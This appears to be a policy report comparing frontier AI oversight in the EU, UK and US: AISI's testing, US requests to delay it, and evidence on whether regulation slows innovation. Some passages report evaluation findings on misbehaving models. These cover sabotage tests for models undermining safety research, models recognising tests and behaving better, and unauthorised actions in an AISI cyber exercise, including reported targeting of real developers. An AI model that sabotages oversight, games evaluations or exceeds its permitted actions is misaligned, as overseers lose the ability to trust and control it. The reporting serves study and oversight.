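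Europe's dependence on American models may restrain the Commission more than tariffs do. Virkkunen has said that powerful models must be safe and that Europeans must have access to them. If the Commission withdrew a leading model, European companies and cyber defenders would lose it while competitors elsewhere kept it. Officials might accept that loss after a serious attack, but they would find it much harder to justify over a late report or a thin evaluation. In November the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that Trump's losses in the midterm elections would make one easier to reach. Similar rules in other large markets would reduce the disadvantage to Europe of withdrawing a model.

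## The United Kingdom: government testing without a statute

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's duties for the most capable models, and no British official has a power designed to keep a dangerous frontier model off the market. Instead, existing regulators each oversee the use of AI in their own field, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release if developers agree. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's expertise but finds that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI.

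### Five principles and the regulators that apply them

A government white paper of March 2023 asked regulators to apply five principles to AI:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

The principles are non-binding guidance. A regulator can fine a company only for breaking a statute that the regulator already enforces, so how well the law protects people depends on which statutes cover a particular use of AI.

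Suppose a British employer buys the CV-screening tool from the earlier example, which scores applicants and shows recruiters the top 50. Three bodies could become involved.

| Body | Law it applies | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator | Data protection law | Demand information, order changes and fine up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
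| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Equality Act 2010 | Investigate suspected discrimination and require the employer to stop it, but not impose fines |
| Employment tribunal | Equality Act 2010 | Award compensation to an applicant who wins a discrimination claim |

None of them has to check the tool before it goes on sale. The ICO came closest in 2024, when it audited several providers of recruitment software with their consent and made almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics and others guessed people's sex or ethnicity from their names. From December 2027, the EU's high-risk rules will require providers to look for these kinds of problems before sale.

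The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes the sector-by-sector approach as adaptable, but warns that many regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise. In hiring, the ICO already has substantial powers, so it is more likely to lack staff who can find a biased scoring system before someone complains.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on decisions that software makes alone. Under the old rule, which Britain inherited from the EU, an organisation could automate a significant decision about someone only if a contract made it necessary, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Act keeps tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other decisions, an organisation can now rely on almost any lawful ground for using personal data. It must tell people about the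 decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

If the employer's software rejects everyone outside the top 50 and no recruiter looks at their applications, the software alone has made those decisions. The employer would once have struggled to justify this without the applicants' consent. It can now argue that it has a legitimate interest in handling applications quickly. The Act counts a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so the rejections might still count as automated if a recruiter approves the list without reading it. Rejected applicants are still entitled to a human review, but only if they ask for one.

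### How AISI arranges a test

No statute sets out how AISI tests a model, and the details vary between developers. AISI and the developers have published enough to show the general pattern.

**Access.** The developer gives AISI a version of the model before launch. This may be a snapshot saved before the developer has finished work on the model, so it can differ from the public version. As at CAISI, some tests use models with their safety filters removed.

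The AI Security Institute has no guaranteed minimum time for testing a model. When it tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its American counterpart in late 2024, the two institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, suggests 20 working days.

AISI tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons, how easily users can get around their safeguards, and whether they might act against their operators' wishes.

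AISI shares its findings with the developer, which can fix problems before launch but does not have to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI's tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

AISI publishes selected results but keeps sensitive findings and some details of its methods private, partly so that nobody can prepare a model for its tests. It does not certify models as safe.

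AISI is large for a body of this kind. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in a speech on 12 October that it had over a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The AI Office's evaluation unit has about a third as many staff.

AISI's current budget is harder to establish. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the autumn Budget put £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The government did not say how much of this AISI would get.

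### What AISI found in 2026

AISI's best-known test of the year was of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that prompted the US government to set up its own review. Part of the test used capture-the-flag tasks, which require a model to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model completed 73% of the expert-level tasks, and that no model could complete any of them before April 2025.

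The other part was a cyber range, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Completing the range takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

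Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The two versions finished "The Last Ones" nine times in twenty attempts between them. If they were equally good at it, luck alone would give the newer one at least this large a lead nearly one time in five. The newer version's success on the second range is firmer evidence of progress. Neither result shows that the model could take over a well-defended company, where security staff might notice the attack and respond.

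AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate, the length grows about 2.8-fold a year, and at the second, about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

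The AI Security Institute also tests for sabotage. It simulates an AI company using a model internally to help with safety research, and looks for signs that the model would undermine the work. Anthropic supplied pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for these tests. The results are harder to interpret than those of hacking tests, because a model that notices it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

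The 19 unauthorised actions described earlier occurred during an AISI testing exercise that ran from 25 to 28 July and consisted of 122 attempts by seven models on two ranges. The actions occurred in ten of those attempts, or about 8%, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI had loosened the usual restrictions for the tests, so this figure does not estimate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

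Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that existing security controls and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI stopped the relevant work and investigated. It is now restricting internet access during tests and adding real-time monitoring. AISI published the results of its investigation even though the incident was embarrassing for a body that advises others on containing AI. Its American counterpart had by then stopped publishing research.

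### When Washington asked developers to bypass AISI

AISI depends on developers for access to their models, and nearly all the leading developers are American. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. American organisations similar to AISI did get access. The decision caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

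The likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior American official who said the request was made "because they're American companies" and called this the policy for each new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

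The administration withdrew the request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report relaying the Telegraph, said developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But AISI had already missed the launch of Mythos 5.1, which came 40 days before the reversal became public.

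Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner asked in Lawfare whether the American review framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House has not released the framework's text, so public evidence cannot settle the question. The reversal suggests that no such restriction currently applies to AISI, but the framework may contain one that officials have waived.

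The order as published could also delay AISI's access, because the US government can see a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. If AISI counts as one of those partners, it would get only two weeks with the model in the earlier example, compared with 44 days for the US government.

Export controls are a stronger barrier to AISI's testing than a White House request, which leaves the developer some choice. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two models, and the wording covered British officials. The department then lifted the controls, and AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July. A new directive like the one in June would make it illegal to give AISI access without a licence.

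### From "safety" to "security"

The government had begun 2025 by presenting AI mainly as a source of growth. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which it published that January, made 50 recommendations, mostly about computing power, data and getting more organisations to use AI. The plan also supported AISI, and the campaign group ControlAI says the government's response promised to make AISI a statutory body.

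In February ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name and narrowed its remit. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse images.

The change had less effect on AISI's frontier testing than the new name implied. AISI set out an approach to loss of control in March 2025, and its sabotage tests a year later dealt directly with misalignment. It mostly gave up subjects that other regulators already covered to some extent, such as discrimination. The drawback is that Britain's strongest technical team no longer examines bias, which is left to regulators with less expertise.

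In October 2025, ministers proposed an AI Growth Lab that would let companies test AI products in real conditions under supervision. The government would temporarily relax particular rules for these tests, but some protections could not be relaxed. A hospital, for example, might try a system that existing rules did not anticipate, and officials could use the results to decide whether to change those rules permanently.

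In May 2026 the government added the idea to its legislative programme. The Regulating for Growth Bill would create "sandboxing powers" across the economy, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). Sandbox trials could produce evidence about how well a product works, but they would not amount to pre-release review of frontier models, because companies would apply to seek relief from a rule, and a developer that needed no relief would not have to take part.

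### The AI Bill that has not appeared

Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto. After winning the election, it made a similar commitment in its first King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws. Around the start of 2025 the government told a parliamentary committee that it would shortly publish a consultation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By mid-2025 ministers were considering a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed legislation further.

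The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI Bill. As of October, the government had still not introduced the promised legislation, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power by then.

The summer's incidents made ministers sound more willing to legislate. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and the measures announced that day included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). But a few days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should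 go and which risks they should address.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave his strongest warning yet that AI could outpace human control. The day before, AISI had written to him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its four aims is to let independent experts check how developers manage risks.

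The Prime Minister's Office did not include a frontier AI bill among the measures it announced that day. It promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services, data centres and IT providers strengthen their defences and report serious attacks within 24 hours. That bill covers the likely victims of an AI-enabled attack and would not require developers to test their models or show them to anyone. In early December 2026, no AI Bill was before Parliament, and the government had given no public date for one.

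The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published its report 12 days before Burnham spoke. The committee identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain models, require safety evidence before release, make companies report incidents and stop a deployment. It also wants controls on how companies use unreleased models internally, stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, and a general duty on developers to prevent harm. The government normally replies to such reports within two months, so its response should be due by about mid-January.

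### Is Britain between the United States and the EU?

For frontier models, Britain ranks high on testing but has the least legal power of the three jurisdictions. Descriptions that place it halfway between the United States and the European Union, as Slaughter and May's briefing does, are common but misleading for these models.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
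| Testing body | CAISI: more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, size not announced | AI Office: 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models | AISI: over 100 technical experts |
| Published test results | Paused in 2026 | No formal evaluation announced | Selected results |
| Power to demand a model for testing | None under the June order | Yes, for stated reasons | None |
| Power to stop a model | Export controls, on an untested legal theory | Yes, under the AI Act | None designed for frontier models |

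The evidence for AISI's technical strength is good but indirect. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that evaluators in several countries, including the United States, use its free testing software, Inspect. Nobody has published a comparison of AISI, CAISI and the AI Office all testing the same model. CAISI may be better than outsiders can tell, because it now keeps its results private.

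Britain's weakness is also specific to frontier models. A rejected job applicant in Britain has a right under national law to challenge an automated decision, which no general American federal law provides. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine online services over illegal content and ask a court to block them. But these powers apply to what a service does to its users, so Ofcom could not use them just because a model was good at hacking.

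Giving AISI a place in statute would not necessarily fix this. The plan SCL describes was meant to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role", so developers could still have refused. Parliament would also have to require companies to provide their models, as the committee wants.

A compulsory system has drawbacks for a country of Britain's size. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, and they could respond by launching later in Britain or not at all. They might also send AISI only what the law required, whereas it now benefits from company engineers who choose to help. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would find British law harder to avoid than its American competitors would.

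The argument for a legal duty is that voluntary cooperation failed in September for reasons unrelated to anything AISI had done. A duty would have given Anthropic a reason to resist the White House's request, though perhaps not enough of one. Its effect would also have depended on what triggered it. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a law that applied when a company released a model in Britain would not have given AISI access to it.

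## Does lighter regulation speed up innovation?

The fear that developers would respond to a British testing law by launching elsewhere is one version of a wider claim, that lighter regulation speeds up innovation. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, describe this as the Trump administration's view for most of the past two years: minimal intervention would keep American AI competitive. The claim combines four predictions:

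- Outside review delays the release of new models.
- Compliance makes AI products more expensive to develop.
- Small companies suffer more from these costs than large ones, so the rules protect incumbents.
- Chinese developers catch up while American ones wait.

Any of these could be true without the others. A review could also delay a model's release without slowing research on the next one, so release dates and the pace of progress need separate estimates.

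### How long a review would delay a release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. The table compares that interval with three possible review windows: 14 days, the 30 days in Trump's June order, and the 90 days in the leaked draft.

How much a review delays release depends on when it starts. If officials start after the developer has finished its own tests, the delay is the full length of the review. If both start on the same day, the delay is only the number of days the review continues after the developer's tests end. The table uses an assumed 28 days for those tests, equal to the 20 working days suggested in the EU's Code of Practice for most evaluations.

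| Review window | Added delay if review follows the developer's tests | Share of the 84-day interval | Added delay if both start together | Share of the 84-day interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days | 17% | None | 0% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 36% | 2 days | 2% |
| 90 days | 90 days | 107% | 62 days | 74% |

A 90-day review that started late would still be running when the developer had the next model ready. The 30-day review delays release by either two days or a month, depending almost entirely on when it starts.

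The delays also do not accumulate if the developer keeps working on the next model during each review. Every release moves back by the same number of days, and the company still releases about 4.3 models a year. If work on the next model had to stop until the review ended, a 30-day review would cut that to 3.2 a year and a 90-day review to 2.1.

These figures come from one interval between releases at one company. For a developer that released a model every six weeks, a 30-day review after the developer's own tests would take up 71% of the interval.

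Testers who start early may examine a version that differs from the finished one. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a way to reduce this problem. The developer would save versions throughout training and send an auditor a fingerprint of each version's exact weights. Each version's waiting period would start the day the auditor received its fingerprint, while training continued. The proposal concerns use inside the company, but a regulator could apply the same method to public releases.

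Hayes and colleagues point out that most businesses that build on frontier models wait out a delay together, so it does not change who is ahead. They identify two exceptions: a competitor might get early access as a trusted partner, or a business might need a particular improvement in the new model. If the new model fixes a known security flaw, a 30-day hold leaves customers exposed for another month. An exemption for urgent fixes would avoid this, and annawang's proposal includes one for emergencies.

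Developers sometimes accept longer delays than any government has asked for. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had held Mythos back for four months. That is longer than the 90-day window in the draft Trump refused to sign. A company can end a voluntary delay when a competitor gets close, which it could not do under a compulsory review. Even so, the example makes it hard to argue that a month's wait would ruin a leading developer.

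### Why a six-week delay may cost only two or three days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a follow-up to Amodei's September call for slower AI development. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and no incident prompted the decision.

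The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the delay to its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

One training run starts six weeks later, but in the forecast the technology reaches a certain level only two to three days later, because that depends on much more than one run. Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks improving their training methods with the models they already have. Pretraining can use those improvements when it starts in January, and the models after it may hardly be late at all. In the forecast, this continuing research makes up for all but about 5–7% of the lost time.

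A shorter delay can have a larger effect if it interrupts that research. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to develop others. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The effects accumulate because the wait applies to every new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once.

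*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is not longer because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

None of these estimates covers a review before public release. A developer could normally keep using the new model internally during such a review, so the review should slow research less than an equally long ban on internal use. It could still slow research somewhat by delaying the revenue that funds it.

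The forecasts are uncertain, and Gould and Bostock's result does not independently support Lifland's. The AI Futures Project also wants a pause in AI research and treats the small effect as a reason for stronger measures, though someone worried about losing innovation could find it reassuring.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company can lose much of its lead over a competitor through a delay that barely changes when the technology arrives.

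### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best causal evidence on comparable regulation comes from the GDPR, which the EU began to enforce in May 2018. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) covers investment deals from 2014 to 2019. It compares industries that rely heavily on personal data with those that do not, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the law.

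This is a triple-difference design. Suppose that after the law, deals in data-heavy European industries fell by 10% while deals in other European industries rose by 5%, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the corresponding gap in the United States was 3 points, the researchers would attribute the remaining 12 points to the law. Comparing industries within Europe removes changes that affected all of Europe, such as a recession, and comparing Europe with the United States removes changes that affected data-heavy industries everywhere.

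Jin and colleagues found a 19.2% relative decline in European deals that involved American investors and no European ones. American investors also became less likely to lead a group of investors or to invest alone. This matters because lead investors assess the company and organise the rest of the funding. The 19.2% figure covers only one kind of deal, so it does not measure the GDPR's effect on European venture capital as a whole.

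Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a larger effect on products. They followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of them. In the quarters after the law took effect, the number of new apps fell by half. Their economic model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them implies that in the long run the law reduces the value consumers get from apps by about a third, so some of the missing apps would have been useful. People gained some privacy in return, because European apps became less intrusive, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from NBER, the American economics institute that published the study.

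These results apply better to some AI rules than to others. The GDPR covers almost every business that handles personal data, including people who make apps in their spare time. The EU's high-risk AI rules are similar because they place continuing duties on many small companies whose products may earn little. An AI start-up in Europe could plausibly have trouble finding an American lead investor for the same reasons.

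Rules for frontier models cover a handful of companies that spend enormous sums on each model, and a few weeks of testing is unlikely to make any of them abandon a launch. The GDPR also does not generally require review before release, so neither study measures the effects of such a review.

### Early evidence on the AI Act

The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so nobody can yet observe what they cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites forecasts that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Both figures are upper limits, and compliance may cost much less for a typical system.

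TechRound's *Experts Comment* cites a February 2026 survey in which 58% of EU and British developers said regulation had delayed their launches. They put their average losses at between €94,000 and €322,000 a year. The survey cannot isolate the effect of the AI Act, because it includes British companies and its questions cover regulation in general. Companies that want lighter rules also have a reason to blame regulation for a late product. Still, the answers are consistent with a reasonable concern that companies may slow down before a law applies because they do not know what it will require.

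Some companies have withheld products from Europe. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) mentions similar statements by Meta and Apple in 2024, before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Europeans who could not use these products were worse off. But a company's explanation does not show which law was responsible, or whether the company had commercial reasons to launch elsewhere first.

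Tomić and Dragičević make the strongest case that EU regulation has not suppressed innovation. They analysed 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office and found no absolute fall in EU patenting after the GDPR, the European Green Deal or the AI Act.

| Field and event | Growth in EU patents | Growth in US patents |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology, after the GDPR | 22.6% | 47.4% |
| Privacy technology, international patents only | 70.9% | 44.2% |
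| Core AI, after the AI Act proposal | 97.9% | 78.6% |

The result for the GDPR depends on which patents Tomić and Dragičević count. The total number of privacy patents grew more slowly in the EU than in the United States, but the number with applicants or inventors from several countries, which tend to be more valuable, grew faster. The EU may have lost mostly minor inventions. They also compared the EU with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path before the GDPR. The EU's share of patents in privacy technology was 4.6 percentage points lower than this comparison predicted, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

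The patent result for the AI Act is much weaker than it looks. The "after" period covers only 2021, the year the Commission proposed the law. Applications filed that year often reflect earlier research, so they provide little evidence about the effect of rules that companies began to face in 2025. Patents are also a poor measure of frontier AI because developers often keep their best methods secret. The figures are evidence against the claim that the proposal caused an immediate collapse, but they cannot rule out a slower decline.

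### Whether the rules protect incumbents

A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's turnover. At the upper estimate of €400,000, the imaginary maker of the CV-screening tool would spend 8% of its €5 million turnover on compliance, while a competitor with a turnover of €1 billion would spend 0.04%. TechRound complains that a three-person start-up faces the same requirements as a company with 10,000 employees. The AI Omnibus has since simplified some paperwork for smaller companies, but they must still do most of the compliance work.

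The claim that regulation favors incumbents is plausible for broad rules that cover many products, and the fall in new apps after the GDPR supports it. The claim is much weaker for frontier AI rules that exempt small companies. California applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which raises costs for incumbents but not for most of their challengers.

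A review can also protect incumbents by giving some of them early access to new models. Hayes and colleagues note that nobody has defined the criteria for becoming a trusted partner under Trump's order. A bank that gets a new model weeks before its competitors gains an advantage unrelated to compliance costs. Publishing the criteria would reduce this problem without ending the review.

### The race with China

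By mid-2026, independent assessments put the best Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. If a review delayed every American release by 30 days and China's progress did not change, the American lead in publicly available models would shrink to between two and seven months. A 90-day delay would shrink it to between zero and five months. The objection to the 90-day draft was therefore reasonable if officials intended the review to start only after developers had finished their own tests.

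Review before release would shrink the American lead only once, because it would delay every model by the same amount. American companies and their government would still have the newer models during the review. But the companies could lose customers, especially abroad, to Chinese models that are available immediately.

A review could also slow any Chinese developer that trains its models on answers from American ones, but probably not by much, since it would delay access to those answers by only a few weeks.

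Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, but wants mandatory outside testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer to the objection about China, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain its rival and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks very low risk would require many years of slower development, which is far longer than the lead allows and would therefore require an agreement with China. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much caution AI needs, but on either view a lead of several months is enough for a review of a few weeks.

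### The cost of not knowing the rules

Light regulation saves companies money only if they can rely on it. American developers had no legal duty to obtain approval in June 2026, but Anthropic's customers still lost Fable 5 for 19 days. Hayes and colleagues now advise businesses not to promise customers features that depend on an unreleased model, and to design software so they can switch to another developer's model. Both precautions cost money, and companies would need them less if the government followed a published procedure with fixed deadlines.

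Clear rules might also encourage investment and adoption. Tomić and Dragičević describe a theory in which companies invest more confidently when they expect a rule to last. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research centre Funcas, applies a similar idea to Europe, arguing that carrying out the AI Act would reduce reliance on American providers if the EU also reforms its capital markets. Funcas is making a policy argument and does not measure the effect. The survey of developers gives the argument some indirect support, because the companies attributed their losses to legal uncertainty, though a clear rule can still be expensive to follow.

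### Why American and European investment totals cannot settle the question

The United States attracts far more AI investment than Europe and regulates AI less. But American companies already led in AI before Trump repealed Biden's reporting duty, so the repeal cannot have caused their lead. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024, while the duty was in force, private AI investment reached $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. That investment does not prove that the duty was harmless, because the duty covered hardly any model then in use.

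Light regulation was evidently not enough to bring Britain American levels of investment. Britain has no general AI statute, but it attracted $4.5 billion in private AI investment in 2024, or about $65 per person, compared with about $320 in the United States.

Much of the remaining difference has other causes. American start-ups can raise money in one deep capital market and sell to more than 300 million people who mostly share a language and a legal system, while European start-ups face national differences in finance, law and language. Industry also pays more for electricity in much of Europe, which makes the region a worse place to run large data centres.

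Tomić and Dragičević tried to separate some of these causes, using data from 33 countries between 2005 and 2023 to explain why the EU spends a smaller share of its economy on research and development than the United States. Fragmented capital markets accounted for 51% of the gap, the mix of industries for 48% and public research spending for 34%. The causes overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Regulation accounted for 1.7%, and its true share could well be zero. But they measured regulation with a general index of product market rules, which does not capture AI law specifically, so a burdensome AI rule could seriously harm AI companies and leave this figure almost unchanged.

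The investment totals are also unreliable. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) calculates that IT infrastructure took 65.21% of AI venture capital in Europe in 2025, but 27.8% in the EU's 27 member states alone. One combination of investor and country explained most of the difference. Very large deals made up about 73% of AI investment worldwide, so a single data centre or funding round can change a region's ranking for the year.

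A better test will be possible after December 2027, when the EU's high-risk rules are due to start for listed uses. Researchers could then repeat the triple-difference method, comparing companies that sell hiring software with companies that sell unregulated business software in Europe and the United States. They would have to allow for companies launching products early to escape the rules, which would make innovation appear to rise just before the deadline and fall just after it.

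## What the changes have done to safety assurance

Even if lighter rules speed up innovation, they may leave outsiders with less reason to believe that a model is safe. This has only partly happened since January 2025. Governments and independent evaluators now have more ways to get information about frontier models, but the US government has stopped publishing what it learns. The biggest setback is that models now often recognise tests, which has little to do with policy and makes a good result weaker evidence of safety than it was two years ago.

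### Who knew what about Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations on 9 November 2026, alongside Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards for everyone else.

| Who | What they received | What they could do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and other US agencies | Probably early access, which Anthropic promised the government in June | Warn Anthropic; the Commerce Department could also try another export control |
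| AISI | A pre-release version to test | Warn Anthropic and publish results |
| AI Office | A Model Report, if Anthropic followed the Code of Practice it signed | Demand more information, or restrict the model under the AI Act |
| METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI | Enough access to report on the model's capabilities | Warn Anthropic and publish results |
| The public | A system card, the technical report that developers publish with a model | Decide whether to use the model |

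The American and European entries are based on what Anthropic had promised, because neither CAISI nor the AI Office appears to have said what it received. Under the Code, the AI Office might not have received Anthropic's full report until 30 November, three weeks after the launch.

AISI's access is better documented, but the dates of that access are not. The White House had asked developers to keep new models from AISI, and that request ended around 11 October. If AISI got Mythos 5.2 only after that, it had the model for at most 20 working days before the release, the same period the Code suggests.

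In autumn 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both published their results, so anyone could read what the US government had found. For Mythos 5.2, a far more capable model, the public has to rely on Anthropic, AISI and METR. In 2024, however, the AI Office did not yet have the right to a Model Report or the power to restrict a model.

The system card gives the public a lot of data but less help in judging it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a trial in which teams had 16 hours to complete research tasks with the model's help, one of them on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that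 the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have crossed it.

That complaint matters more than the card's length, because a reader who knows the result but not the pass mark can't check the decision or tell how close the next model is likely to come to that mark.

### Indexes of what developers disclose

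Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its 100 indicators cover topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the model. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

The drop exaggerates the change, because the researchers revised their indicators and added companies they had not scored before, including xAI. It is also not good evidence about the repeal of Biden's reporting duty, because companies sent those reports to the government in confidence, so the duty would not have raised a score based on public disclosure.

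The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades companies on their safety practices as well as their openness. The panel uses public documents and answers to a questionnaire. The highest grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

An index can measure whether a company reports something, but not whether the report is true. The same limit applies to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula. Simula assessed how transparent and verifiable that card was compared with four earlier ones from Anthropic and cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. Checking a company's claims requires access to its staff and internal records.

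### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

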